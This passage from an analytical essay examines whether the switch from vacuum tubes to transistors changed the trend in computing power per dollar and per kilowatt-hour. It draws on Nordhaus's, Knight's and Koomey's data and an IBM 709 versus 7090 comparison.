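The historical chart's accuracy depends partly on which machines it includes. "Famous" computers are not a random sample, because machines often become famous for being unusually fast or the first of their kind, and people forget the disappointing ones. The chart also has only 49 machines over more than a century, or four or five per decade, which is very few for judging what happened between 1955 and 1965.

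The choice matters because machines of the same date differed widely. Nordhaus's figures for 1960 include two American computers, Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-1 and the IBM 1620. A unit of computing power cost 25 cents on the PDP-1 and $55.70 on the 1620, a ratio of about 225. Some of that gap may be error, since the 1620's figures come directly from Moravec. But a chart with only one of these machines for 1960 could show a sharp rise or a collapse, depending on which was chosen. Moravec notes that the spread had narrowed by the 1990s and credits competition, which eliminated poor machines more quickly.

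Then there is the question of what counts as the price. IBM sold its 650 to customers, while ENIAC, Whirlwind and BRLESC were one-off machines for the US military, with no market price at all. Nordhaus uses construction costs for these, and the notes to the appendix show how much those can vary:

- Whirlwind appears at $3 million, an estimate of construction costs alone, because basic research made up a large part of the project's spending. An earlier source has the 1950 version at a little over $700,000.
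- EDSAC appears at $100,000, which is Moravec's figure. The real cost could have been anywhere between £2,500 and $1 million.
- The mechanical Zuse Z1 of 1938 has no known price, so the figure is what a reconstruction cost in 1989.
- The Japanese ETL Mark III and Mark IV, the earliest transistor computers in the data, appear at $8,000 and $15,000. Those are the costs of components only, because the laboratory was already paying the researchers.

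The Japanese machines make it especially hard to tell whether transistors caused a jump. On these figures, the Mark III, a Japanese transistor machine from 1956, provides computing power at a third of the cost of IBM's 704, a tube machine from the same year. At least part of that difference comes from free labour, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the transistor.

Moravec and Kurzweil both divide computing power by the purchase price. Nordhaus adds operating costs and spreads the purchase price over the machine's use, assuming a real interest rate of 10 percent, depreciation of 20 percent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. Leaving out operating costs makes little difference for a large computer. They add only 8 percent for the IBM 7090, a $3 million transistor machine of 1959. But for a desk calculator, the operator's pay is nearly the whole cost. Including it raises the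 cost of a unit of computing power on the Marchant Model M of 1935 from $613 to $9,250.

Including operating costs greatly changes how much progress seems to have come from the move to electronics. From the Marchant to the IBM 704, computing became about 210 times cheaper by purchase price and about 3,000 times cheaper with operating costs included. A chart of purchase prices also leaves out much of what transistors offered. If a transistor machine uses 90 percent less power than a tube machine of the same speed and price, as IBM said of its 608, both sit at the same point on Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts. Neither these charts nor Nordhaus's measure includes reliability.

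### The weak evidence before 1945

The claim that the trend goes back to 1900 depends on the worst data. Nordhaus and a research assistant, Eric Weese, assembled figures for 20 pre-war machines from historical sources, and found performance estimates that differed by up to a factor of three. Many of the machines could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition. The size of a calculator's memory isn't clearly defined, so Nordhaus counts it as one word for machines that work by advancing a counter.

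Some of the entries are hard to believe. The figures that Nordhaus took from Moravec include an IBM tabulator of 1919 that cost $20,000 and was barely faster than a person with pencil and paper. An automatic tabulator of 1902, which Nordhaus and Weese researched themselves, scores 40 times higher than the IBM machine. Code-breaking machines such as Britain's wartime Colossus are hard to score for a different reason. Colossus made logical comparisons on characters from a paper tape, so its score depends on how many comparisons someone counts as equal to one addition.

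The two main accounts of the period disagree, which is unsurprising given how poor the data are. Moravec finds a thousandfold improvement from 1900 to 1940, which looks like a slower stretch of exponential growth. Nordhaus finds "perhaps a factor of 10" between the skilled clerk and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, then a sharp acceleration around 1940, which looks like near-stagnation followed by a trend break. Nordhaus did the more careful work on the early machines, so his account is more likely to be right. If it is, exponential growth in computing power per dollar began with relays and tubes, and Kurzweil's first paradigm barely belongs on the curve.

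### One set of numbers, used several times

Several later studies found growth rates close to Moravec's, but the sources of their data make this weaker confirmation than it seems. AI Impacts traced the sources used in the main studies. The main alternatives to Moravec's data come from the computing researcher John McCallum and from Kenneth Knight, who rated computers at the RAND Corporation in the 1960s.

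| Study | Main source of older data | Years for tenfold growth in computing power per dollar since the 1940s |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Moravec, with checks and additions | 5 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Koh and Magee, who relied largely on Moravec | 5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | McCallum | 5.6 |

Kurzweil's sources include Moravec's work and overlap with Nordhaus's. The source list for the 49-machine chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations per Second per $1,000, Logarithmic Plot*, names Moravec's computer data and Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Nordhaus also used two of the list's other sources, a popular history of computers and an Army history of its own machines. The source list for a longer chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing*, also names Moravec's data.

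The agreement between the first two rows of the table is therefore very weak evidence that their figures are right. The third row is a more useful check, since McCallum's data do not appear to come directly from Moravec. It shows somewhat slower growth, with a tenfold increase every 5.6 years instead of every 5, which adds up to a factor of about 20 over 60 years. AI Impacts suspects that even this dataset shares some sources with the others, and recommends that someone check Moravec's numbers.

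Nordhaus marks 89 of the 187 machines in his 2002 study as coming unchanged from Moravec. Many of those are personal computers from the 1990s. The overlap is smaller around the switch to transistors, where only five of the 23 machines dated 1955 to 1965 are Moravec's. But 22 of those 23 machines have scores that use Moravec's formula, either alone or averaged with Knight's. If the formula's weights are biased against tube machines or transistor machines, correcting the prices and speeds won't remove the bias.

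Knight's index is the best check on that. It includes the time a computer spends reading input and printing results, and it gives memory far more weight: doubling the memory raises the score by about 40 percent. Knight also took the mix of operations from real programs, including 100 scientific problems, whereas Moravec assumed seven additions for every multiplication. An online copy of what appears to be McCallum's table, *cpu performance*, lists Knight's 1966 article as the source of its earliest entries, so Sandberg and Bostrom's result probably depends on Knight's figures for these years. Knight wrote soon after the transition, but Nordhaus could not find any of the data behind the index.

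## The cost of computation before and after transistors were adopted

Moravec and Kurzweil drew trends that run through the switch to transistors without an obvious break, but neither tested for one. The 2007 version of Nordhaus's study comes closer to a test by estimating, with standard errors, how fast the cost of computation fell in each decade. By these estimates, the cost fell almost as fast in the decade after 1955 as in the decade before. This is only weak evidence that the trend continued through the switch, because the estimates are imprecise and the method cannot detect a one-time jump.

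### How Nordhaus measured the cost

No single test of performance suits both a desk calculator and a modern PC, so Nordhaus combined several. He scored machines from before about 1944 by how fast they add, and those from the next three decades mostly with Knight's and Moravec's formulas. For newer machines he used benchmarks, which are standard programs that testers run and time. All the scores are multiples of the speed of a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80.

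Small errors at each join could add up to a large one over a trillionfold range. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus's timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a PC. Moravec's formula puts that PC at 470 billion times the speed of a person, and the joined-up series puts it at 410 billion. The two figures agree closely, but the comparison only checks the two ends of the series, so they would still agree if Nordhaus had rated the machines of 1960 far too high or too low.

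Nordhaus calculated costs as he did in 2002, but assumed depreciation of 10 percent a year instead of 20. This lowers the capital cost of a $1 million computer from $150 to $100 an hour, before operating costs. The trend hardly changes, because the capital cost of every machine falls by the same proportion.

### The decades before and after 1955

Nordhaus then fitted a spline, a line made of straight pieces joined end to end, to the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted cost in 235 observations. The equation is

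$$\ln(\text{cost}) = \alpha + \beta_0 t + \beta_1 (t-1945)_+ + \beta_2 (t-1955)_+ + \cdots + \beta_6 (t-1995)_+,$$

where $(t-1955)_+$ is zero until 1955 and then counts the years since. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is therefore the change of slope in 1955, and the slope in any decade is the sum of the coefficients up to that point. In the table, a negative change means that the cost started falling faster. The halving times follow from Nordhaus's rates.

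| Period | Change of slope at the start | Standard error | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | | | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | −0.445 | 0.065 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | +0.026 | 0.108 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | +0.062 | 0.098 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | +0.147 | 0.078 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | −0.527 | 0.083 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
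| From 1995 | +0.135 | 0.114 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The change in 1955 is about a quarter of its standard error, so the regression shows no sign of a trend break when transistors arrived. If anything, the cost fell slightly more slowly afterwards.

However, the standard error is large. A rough 95 percent interval, about two standard errors either way, puts the change in slope between −0.19 and +0.24. If we take the 45.1 percent for the previous decade as exact, the cost could have fallen by anywhere from 21 to 64 percent a year between 1955 and 1965. At 21 percent, computing would have become about 8 times cheaper over the decade, and at 64 percent about 600 times. Nordhaus's regression is therefore consistent with transistors having halved the pace of progress or raised it by a third.

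A jump is harder still to rule out. The fitted line can't step, so a sudden fall in cost around 1960 would appear as a steeper slope for the whole decade. An eightfold jump added to the earlier 45 percent a year would raise the decade's average to about 66 percent, which is just outside the rough interval, so there is some evidence against a jump of that size. A twofold jump would raise the average only to 52 percent, well within the interval. A larger jump could also fit if progress was slower in the rest of the decade. For example, a fourfold jump plus a steady 29 percent a year would cut the cost over ten years by as much as a steady 42.5 percent a year.

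Nordhaus's second method handles jumps better. It compares the median machine of one decade with the median machine of the next, so a lasting jump in between adds to the measured fall in cost. The published median for the 1950s needs correcting first. Nordhaus's table gives it as $76.40 per million units of computing power, three times the figure for the 1940s. This is almost certainly a misprint for 76 cents, because the growth rates Nordhaus calculates from the table are consistent only with the smaller number.

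With that correction, the median cost fell from 76 cents in the 1950s to 3.4 cents in the 1960s, a factor of about 23. Nordhaus's rates imply that the two medians are about 7.3 years apart. If the cost had kept falling at the rate between the 1940s and the 1950s, 38.9 percent a year, it would have dropped by a factor of 17 over those years. Computing power per dollar in the 1960s was therefore about 30 percent higher than the earlier rate would have produced, a difference of less than a year of progress. The 1940s median is an unreliable baseline because there were so few machines, but this comparison makes a large and lasting jump look unlikely.

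### Knight's faster years after 1959

Ten-year periods are long for studying a change that took about ten years. *Changes in Computer Performance* (Knight, 1966) provides finer-grained data, rating 225 general-purpose computers introduced between 1944 and 1963. It scores each machine separately for scientific work and for commercial work such as payroll, and compares the scores with the machine's rental cost.

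Knight found no way to measure how much memory improves performance, so he asked 43 engineers, programmers and other knowledgeable people for their opinions and built the answers into the formula. Knight also dropped machines that lagged well behind others of their date, because the aim was to show the best that money could buy. The result for scientific work is

$$\ln C = 8.97 - 0.519 \ln P + \text{shift},$$

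where $P$ is operations per second and $C$ is the number of seconds of machine time that a dollar buys. The shift is zero for 1962, −1.07 for 1959 and −2.50 for 1950–52.

With $C$ held fixed, the change in $\ln P$ equals the change in the shift divided by 0.519, which shows how much more power the same rent bought. Between 1950–52 and 1962, $\ln P$ rose by 2.50 / 0.519, or 4.8, so the same rent bought about 120 times as much computing power after roughly eleven years. The table shows the same calculation for shorter periods, using the middle year of each of Knight's groups.

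| Period | Scientific work | Commercial work |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–52 to 1953–54 | 40% a year | 62% a year |
| 1953–54 to 1959 | 32% | 24% |
| 1959 to 1962 | 69% | 62% |
| Whole period | 44% | 43% |

These logarithmic rates for the whole period are very close to Nordhaus's 45.1 and 42.5 percent, but the two studies aren't independent, because Nordhaus took performance estimates for 1945 to 1966 partly from Knight. Knight's headline figures are higher, at 81 percent a year for scientific work and 87 percent for commercial work. Part of the difference is that these are ordinary percentages rather than logarithmic rates, but even as an ordinary percentage, the rate from Knight's equations is only about 55 percent. The most likely explanation is that Knight took a simple average of the yearly percentages, which overstates compound growth when the rate varies a lot.

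Progress was relatively slow in the later 1950s, when transistor computers were coming onto the market. Its pace then roughly doubled between 1959 and 1962, when new designs used transistors throughout. By 1962 a given rent bought two to three times as much computing as it would have if the average pace from 1951 to 1959 had continued. Nordhaus's regression would not show this, because the slow and fast years both fall between 1955 and 1965 and largely cancel out.

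This apparent acceleration is the best evidence in the cost data that transistors made a difference, but it is weak. Knight's standard errors give a range of 45 to 93 percent a year for the rate of progress in scientific work after 1959, and 21 to 103 percent for commercial work, so the commercial figures are compatible with no acceleration. Knight attributed the rapid commercial progress of 1953–54 to magnetic tape, which made reading and writing data much faster, but found no simple explanation for the other variations. The curves also stop in 1962, too early to show whether the faster pace lasted.

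There are also doubts about Knight's data. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) refitted his published figures and could not reproduce one of the main results. Knight found that a scientific computer's performance rose with its cost to the power 1.92, while the new fit gives an exponent of 3.56. For commercial work the exponents are closer, at 2.18 and 2.38. The analysis also points out that Knight doesn't explain where the rental costs came from, and that rental prices may have been very flexible.

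In the reanalysis, the cost of time on a computer of given power fell by 15 percent a year from 1953 to 1961. Combined with the reanalysis's exponents, this means that a given rent bought 33 percent more commercial computing and 50 percent more scientific computing each year, in logarithmic terms. Knight's equations give 32 and 42 percent for the same years. The disagreement about the exponent therefore affects the estimated growth rate, but growth is rapid in both cases.

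### Why price studies find slower progress

Knight set out to test Herb Grosch's proposal from the late 1940s that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost, so that paying twice as much buys four times the power. The exponents near 2 agree with this proposal, known as Grosch's law, although Knight suspected that manufacturers might have set their prices with the law in mind. The most powerful machines of the day, such as IBM's Stretch, did worse than the law predicts.

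Because of Grosch's law, the measured rate of improvement depends on whether computing power or rent is held fixed. In Knight's equation for scientific work, a computer of fixed power became cheaper by 23 percent a year, while the power available for a fixed rent rose by 44 percent a year. The second rate is higher because the saving could go towards a larger machine, which gave more computing for each dollar.

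Economists who study computer prices usually track the price of a fixed amount of computing power. Gregory Chow's 1967 study, which Nordhaus credits with starting the economics of the computer, covers 1955 to 1965, the years of the transistor transition. Chow described each computer by its multiplication time, memory size and access time, and estimated how prices changed for a given combination of the three. The result is a hedonic price index, which adjusts for changes in a product's characteristics. If a transistor machine multiplied faster for the same price, Chow's method would count that as a fall in price, but it would miss savings on electricity and repairs.

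Early hedonic studies found that prices fell by 15 to 30 percent a year, according to Nordhaus. *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices*, which reworks Chow's data and three other data sets, finds an average fall of 19.8 percent a year from 1951 to 1984. That is 22 percent in logarithmic terms, almost the same as Knight's rate for a scientific computer of fixed power. Because this figure is an average over 33 years, it can't show what happened in 1960. The hedonic figures are about half of Nordhaus's for the 1950s, but much of the gap could come from the difference between buying the same machine for less and buying a bigger machine for the same money.

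The researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom measured computing power per dollar directly, as Nordhaus did. AI Impacts reports that they found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years (95 percent interval 5.3 to 5.9 years), which is a logarithmic growth rate of 41 percent a year. When they measured performance in FLOPS (calculations per second on numbers with a decimal point), the tenfold gain took 7.7 years, or 30 percent a year. The difference between the two rates shows how much the estimate depends on the kind of calculation measured. The interval is fairly narrow, but it describes the long-run average and is little guide to growth in any one decade.

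### The breaks in 1944 and 1985

The trend in Nordhaus's data does break earlier, in the mid-1940s. The change of slope in 1945 is nearly seven times its standard error, and a separate test gives 1944 as the most likely date, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. This break coincides with the first relay and tube computers, so a change of switching device can accompany a change in the trend.

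The early electronic computers were much faster than the calculators before them, but extremely expensive. Median computing power rose 94-fold from 1900–1939 to the 1940s, while the cost per unit of computing power fell only 3.6-fold. The large savings came over the following decade, as the new machines improved.

The break in 1985 is almost as clear statistically, at more than six times its standard error, but it has no such explanation. Computers had used transistors for 25 years by then and microprocessors for 14. Nordhaus remarks that the enormous gains of the three decades before he wrote came from improving one underlying technology, stored-program computers running on Intel microprocessors descended from a 1971 chip. The fastest progress in the record, 74.3 percent a year from 1985 to 1995, therefore happened without any change of switching device.

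The record can also be described as smooth growth with a steadily shrinking doubling time, rather than as a few separate breaks. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* finds that the data on several technologies are compatible with this pattern. The pattern fits the contrast between the slow decades before the war and the fast ones after it, but it fits the period from 1965 to 1985 badly, because progress slowed down during those twenty years.

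### The slow decades after chips arrived

The cost of computation fell more slowly in the two decades from 1965 to 1985 than in any other decade after the war, even though Moore's Law held throughout. From 1975 to 1985 it fell by only 21.6 percent a year, while the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew by 35 percent a year. Nordhaus could not determine the timing or the cause of the slowdown. In the regression, most of it comes after 1975, but in the comparison of medians it starts in the 1960s.

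The slowdown is probably not a quirk of one dataset. Sandberg and Bostrom found that growth in computing power per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to a tenfold gain every 3.5 years. Their finding is not independent confirmation, because they used data from McCallum, as Nordhaus did in 2007. But Nordhaus's earlier version, which relied more on Moravec, showed a similar pattern, which AI Impacts summarises as growth of less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent after 1980.

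Part of the slowdown could come from joining different measures of performance. Nordhaus's series moves from Knight's formula to benchmarks between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. If the ratings for machines around 1985 are too low by a factor of five, correcting them would raise the rate for 1975–1985 from 22 to 38 percent and lower the next decade's from 74 to 58 percent, removing a good part of both the slowdown and the 1985 break. But the clock speed of the median machine, which doesn't depend on any formula or benchmark, shows the same pattern. It rose by 23.5 percent a year between the 1950s and the 1960s, then by 13.2 percent, 4.2 percent and 30 percent.

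Another possible explanation is that the machines got smaller. The median computer of the 1980s had only half the memory of the 1970s median and barely twice the computing power, presumably because small computers made up more of the data. If large machines gave more computing per dollar, as Grosch's law states, a move to smaller ones would make progress look slow.

A rough calculation (not Nordhaus's) shows how much this could matter. Suppose the price of a computer is proportional to the square root of its power, and the price of a machine of fixed power falls at a rate $s$. If the typical machine's power grows at a rate $g$, then the cost per unit of power falls at the rate

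$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}g.$$

Subtracting half the growth in power from Nordhaus's figures therefore gives the fall in price for a machine of fixed power.

| Medians compared | Growth in power | Fall in cost per unit of power | Implied fall for a fixed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1950s | 47.2% | 38.9% | 15% |
| 1950s to 1960s | 44.0% | 42.7% | 21% |
| 1960s to 1970s | 24.9% | 31.1% | 19% |
| 1970s to 1980s | 7.9% | 28.8% | 25% |
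| 1980s to 1990s | 53.7% | 74.2% | 47% |

On this assumption, the slowdown disappears but the late acceleration remains. However, Grosch's law may not have held for long enough. Knight's data end in 1967, and small computers may well have been the cheaper way to compute once microprocessors were common. If so, the move to smaller machines would have made progress look faster, and the slowdown would be even harder to explain.

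Whatever the cause, the cost of computation fell more slowly after chips replaced discrete transistors than it had with vacuum tubes, even though chips improved at a famous rate. This period shows that a new device is a poor guide to the pace of progress over the next decade or two.

### The cost since 2006

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) covers the period up to 2022, using the prices and benchmark scores of processors. Its figures do not strictly continue Nordhaus's, because he priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced only the processor. Their benchmarks also come mainly from the makers of high-end servers.

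They report growth rates in base-10 logarithms, while Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so their rates must be multiplied by 2.303 before they can be compared with his. Their average fall of 19.5 percent a year for 2000–2005 becomes 45 on Nordhaus's scale, compared with his 60.8. The table below uses the converted figures. A CPU is a computer's general-purpose processor, and a GPU is a graphics processor, which does many simple calculations at once and now does most of the computation in training AI systems.

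| Period | CPUs, average of four benchmarks | CPUs, range | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 45% | 25% to 60% | |
| 2005–2015 | 21% | 14% to 25% | 33% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | −14% to 12% | 19% |

The range is wide because two of the benchmarks time a single task, while the other two measure how much work a processor gets through when it runs many tasks at once. Processors with several cores do much better on the second kind. The −14 percent means that single tasks with decimal numbers became more expensive after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing pushed up prices, and that the chip shortages from 2020 pushed them up further. Without the benchmark that gave −14 percent, the average fall for 2015–2022 would be 9 percent a year, still the slowest since the war.

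Coyle and Hampton conclude that the slowdown began in the mid-2010s, but their own estimates don't support this very well. The average rate for CPUs more than halves after 2005, and the change is statistically significant for three of the four benchmarks. The abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), dates the slowdown to 2010. Their regression can't date it precisely, because it allows the trend to change only in 2005 and 2015. A slowdown after 2005 would make sense, since Dennard scaling had just ended.

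Including GPUs makes the recent fall in cost look faster, but nobody knows what share of computing they do. Coyle and Hampton therefore try several assumptions about that share, and estimate that the combined cost fell by between 4 and 19 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. In *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, a summary of the work, Hampton (2023) says that computing is about 100 times cheaper than in 2000 on cautious assumptions, and closer to 300 times cheaper if GPU use has grown quickly. CPUs and GPUs are both made of transistors, so these savings came from arranging the same switching device differently.

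GPU performance alone overstates how quickly the cost of computing has fallen. According to "Huang's law", a rule of thumb that Coyle and Hampton plot for comparison, GPU performance doubles about every 1.08 years. In their data, the cost of GPU computing halved every 2.1 years until 2015 and every 3.7 years after that. Higher GPU prices explain at least some of the difference. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that better performance in modern GPUs has generally come with higher prices and greater energy use, unlike CPU gains in the late twentieth century.

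## Where the switch to transistors does show in the record

The switch to transistors barely shows in the cost of computation, but it shows clearly in the amount of electricity computation uses. *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009) reports a "large jump" in efficiency between tube and transistor machines. Neither this report nor the 2011 article that followed it gives the size of the jump, but records of individual machines allow an estimate.

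### Computations per kilowatt-hour

The measure in both versions of the study is

$$\text{computations per kWh} = \frac{\text{computations in an hour at full load}}{\text{kilowatt-hours used in that hour}}.$$

Most of the performance figures come from Nordhaus. The study uses only measured values for electricity, because guesses about power use would have been much less reliable than guesses about speed. The main source for machines up to the early 1960s is a set of surveys that Martin Weik compiled for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL).

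Computations per kilowatt-hour and Nordhaus's computations per dollar use the same performance figures, so if one jumps and the other doesn't, the formulas for rating performance can't be the reason. The likely explanation is that transistors cut a computer's power use much more than its price, although the efficiency data also cover fewer machines.

The 2011 article by Koomey and colleagues gives these doubling times:

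| Machines | Period | Doubling time for computations per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly tube computers | 1946–1958 | 1.35 years |
| Personal computers | 1975–2009 | 1.52 years |
| All computers | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years |

For the years in between, the article says only that efficiency rose even faster during the switch to transistors and more slowly in the discrete-transistor era. The overall trend gives a rough estimate of the rate. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, or about 40 times. About 9 of those doublings came in the tube years and 22 after 1975, which leaves 9 for the 17 years from 1958 to 1975, or one every 1.9 years. If the transistor itself brought a tenfold gain, that was 3.3 of the 9 doublings, and efficiency otherwise doubled only once every 3.1 years. These numbers are approximate because separately fitted lines need not meet end to end.

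The long-run average hides both the fast period and the slow one because they cancel out. The jump put transistor machines above the long-run trend, and slower growth then brought them back to it. Someone comparing only 1950 with 1975 would find growth close to the usual rate and could easily conclude that nothing special had happened in between.

A good statistical fit doesn't rule this out either. *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey 2010) reports an R² of 0.983 for all computers, which means that a single straight line accounts for 98.3 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale. But efficiency grew about a trillionfold over the period, so if the machines came at even intervals, the remaining 1.7 percent would still put a typical one off the line by a factor of nearly three. The line also hid a trend break in the same data. In *Our latest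 on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey describes going back to the 2011 data and finding that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000.

The 2011 article reports that in 1959, 1960 and 1961, the most efficient computers did about a hundred times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. In the 2000s, the spread within a year was only a factor of two or three. The switch to transistors accounts for only part of the hundredfold gap, since the power saving for a single logic gate was about tenfold, according to the 2009 version. The rest must come from other differences between the machines, which could be very large even between two transistor computers of the same year, as the costs of the PDP-1 and the IBM 1620 show.

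### IBM's 709 and 7090

Comparing two similar machines gives a better estimate. IBM's 709 was a large scientific computer built with tubes. According to the Computer History Museum, a transistor version, the 7090, replaced it a year later. Both machines worked with 36-bit numbers, and the 7090 could run programs written for the 709.

IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959), a bulletin for customers, compares how long the two machines took to perform basic operations. Floating-point numbers are numbers stored with an exponent, as in scientific notation.

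| Operation | 709 (microseconds) | 7090 (microseconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Multiplication | 190 | 27.8 | 6.8 |
| Division | 240 | 33.6 | 7.1 |
| Floating-point addition | 84 | 14.6 | 5.8 |
| Floating-point multiplication | 170 | 26.5 | 6.4 |

The bulletin rates the 7090 overall as at least five times as fast as the 709, and a later IBM manual gives a figure of about six times. The physics laboratory CERN installed a 7090 in 1963, and its *Just add "0"* rates the machine as about four times as powerful as the 709.

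Part of the 7090's gain in speed over the 709 came from faster memory rather than from transistors in the arithmetic circuits. Both computers kept their data in magnetic cores, small rings that each store one bit, though transistor circuits may have helped IBM run the 7090's memory faster. By BRL's figures, a memory cycle, the time needed to reach a number in core memory, took 12 microseconds on the 709 and 2.18 on the finished 7090, slightly faster than the bulletin had promised. An addition took exactly two memory cycles on both machines, so it sped up by the same factor as memory, about 5.5. Multiplication depends more on the arithmetic circuits, and it sped up more, needing at most 14 memory cycles on the 7090 and up to 20 on the 709.

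The 7090 also moved data faster. It could use up to eight input and output channels, compared with six on the 709, and its fastest tape units read 62,500 characters a second instead of 15,000. Nearly all of that fourfold gain came from the tape itself, which held 2.8 times as many characters per inch and ran 1.5 times as fast. A customer who mostly read tapes would have seen a large improvement that had little to do with transistors.

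The 709 is a flattering baseline, too, because it was hardly faster than its own predecessor. IBM's *709 7090 General Information Manual* (1960) gives approximate times for the same problem on four machines:

| Computer | Switching device | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 701 | Tubes | 2 minutes |
| IBM 704 | Tubes | 30 seconds |
| IBM 709 | Tubes | 25 seconds |
| IBM 7090 | Transistors | 5 seconds |

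The 7090, which used transistors, was five times as fast as the vacuum-tube 709. But the 704 had already been four times as fast as the 701, and both of those machines used vacuum tubes. Judged by speed alone, the switch to transistors looks like another good upgrade.

### The same pair in dollars and kilowatts

BRL's *IBM 709* (1961), an entry in Weik's survey, records what users of the 709 paid and what they measured. The survey has a similar entry for the 7090. Space Technology Laboratories, an aerospace company in California, and the University of California's Livermore laboratory appear in both entries.

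| | 709 | 7090 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, Space Technology Laboratories | $2,558,800 | $2,949,000 |
| Monthly rent, Space Technology Laboratories | $53,900 | $66,100 |
| Power, Livermore | 134 kW | 28 kW |
| Floor area of the machine, Livermore | 250 sq ft | 200 sq ft |
| Productive hours out of hours attempted each week, Livermore | 145 of 161 | 110 of 150 |

The transistor machine cost 15 percent more to buy and 23 percent more to rent. If it was five times as fast, a dollar of rent bought about four times as much computing. The gain is a little over threefold with CERN's estimate of the speed, and nearly fivefold with the highest of IBM's estimates. The two installations may not have had identical equipment, so the rents are only roughly comparable.

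Power use fell almost fivefold. Since the machine was also about five times as fast, computations per kilowatt-hour rose roughly 24-fold, or 19- to 29-fold depending on the speed estimate. This change was much larger than the change in cost, which helps explain why transistors stand out in the efficiency series but not in the cost series. It also explains much of the hundredfold spread around 1960.

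The survey lists Livermore's 709 as using 192 kilowatts and 134 kilovolt-amperes, but its stated power factor of 0.70 makes sense only if the two numbers are swapped, so the table uses 134 kilowatts. For the 7090, the manufacturer's entry gives 5.8 kilowatts, and two customers give nearly the same number. That probably covers only the processor, since Livermore measured 28 kilowatts and Space Technology Laboratories reported a similar load. Treating 5.8 kilowatts as the full load would overstate the 7090's efficiency almost fivefold. The survey is one of the main sources for the efficiency study, so such mistakes could have exaggerated the jump in efficiency it reports.

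IBM claimed a smaller saving, of up to 70 percent for the computer and its air conditioning together. Livermore's figures fit this claim well. The laboratory listed the same 22 kilowatts of air conditioning for both machines, so its total fell 68 percent, from 156 kilowatts to 50.

The component prices in the survey show why such a large saving in power did so little for the price:

- The processor went up from $500,000 to $707,500.
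- A core memory of 32,768 words cost $940,000 for the 709 and $950,000 for the 7090, though the second was over five times as fast.
- Power supplies and distribution units came to about $200,000 for the 709, while the 7090 needed only a $60,000 converter.

Savings on power equipment thus offset about two thirds of the increase in the processor's price. Memory was the largest item on both bills, and its price hardly changed, so a cheaper or better switch could affect only part of what customers paid for. Lower electricity costs also made little difference, because operating costs were a small part of the total for a computer this large.

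Customers evidently thought the 7090 was worth its higher price. In the 1961 survey, about a dozen of the organisations with a 709 were planning or considering a move to the 7090, although most had received their 709s, which used tubes, only in 1958 or 1959.

### Size and reliability

Floor space fell much less than power use. IBM said the 7090 could save as much as 50 percent of the 709's floor space, but Livermore's machine took up only 20 percent less, and Space Technology Laboratories' computer area fell from 2,000 square feet to 1,700. A transistor is far smaller than a tube, but an installation also included tape drives, printers, card machines and room for people to reach them.

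The evidence on reliability is mixed. General Electric reported an average of 110 hours between errors on its 7090 in the summer of 1960. The figures for the 709 run from 3.5 hours at a Navy missile range to a week at Cape Canaveral, with 75 hours at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some of this variation must come from how each site counted errors and maintained its machine. One 709 user blamed months of trouble on humidity, temperature and power failures.

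The transistor 7090 at first did no better than the 709 in the share of attempted running time that produced useful work. Most 709 sites reported well over 90 percent. General Electric's 7090 reached 92 percent, and Livermore's fell short of 75 percent, compared with 90 percent for the laboratory's 709. The Livermore figure covers only the first two weeks after the 7090 passed its acceptance test, when early faults are likely, so it is weak evidence of how the machine performed later. Still, a customer in July 1960 could not count on an immediate gain in reliability from switching to transistors.

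Even so, transistor computers had become much more reliable in five years. General Electric's 110 hours between errors is about seventy times the figure for Manchester's experimental machine of 1955, although the two computers were very different.

### What early transistors were good for

The arithmetic unit of the 7090, a large computer, contained 20,000 transistors. At the early price of $20 each, they would have cost $400,000, more than half of what IBM eventually charged for the whole processor. The 709's arithmetic unit used 14,500 diodes for much of its logic and had only 2,000 tubes, which would have cost $2,000 at $1 each.

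A 7090 built in 1953 would therefore have used much less electricity but given poor value for money. Early transistors had no clear speed advantage to make up for this. By the time IBM shipped the 7090 in late 1959, transistors were cheaper, faster and more reliable. Switching to transistors could save power almost from the start, but it could not save money until transistors improved.

Transistors caught on first where power and size mattered most. The US Air Force, TRADIC's customer, wanted electronics that an aircraft could carry. Hearing aids with tubes drained their batteries continuously because the tubes' heaters had to stay hot, and they usually needed a second, high-voltage battery. Wearers had to carry both batteries and keep replacing them, so even an expensive transistor could quickly pay for itself by saving on batteries. The American company Sonotone began selling a hearing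 aid with one transistor at the end of 1952. It still contained two small tubes, so the switch was gradual even within a single product.

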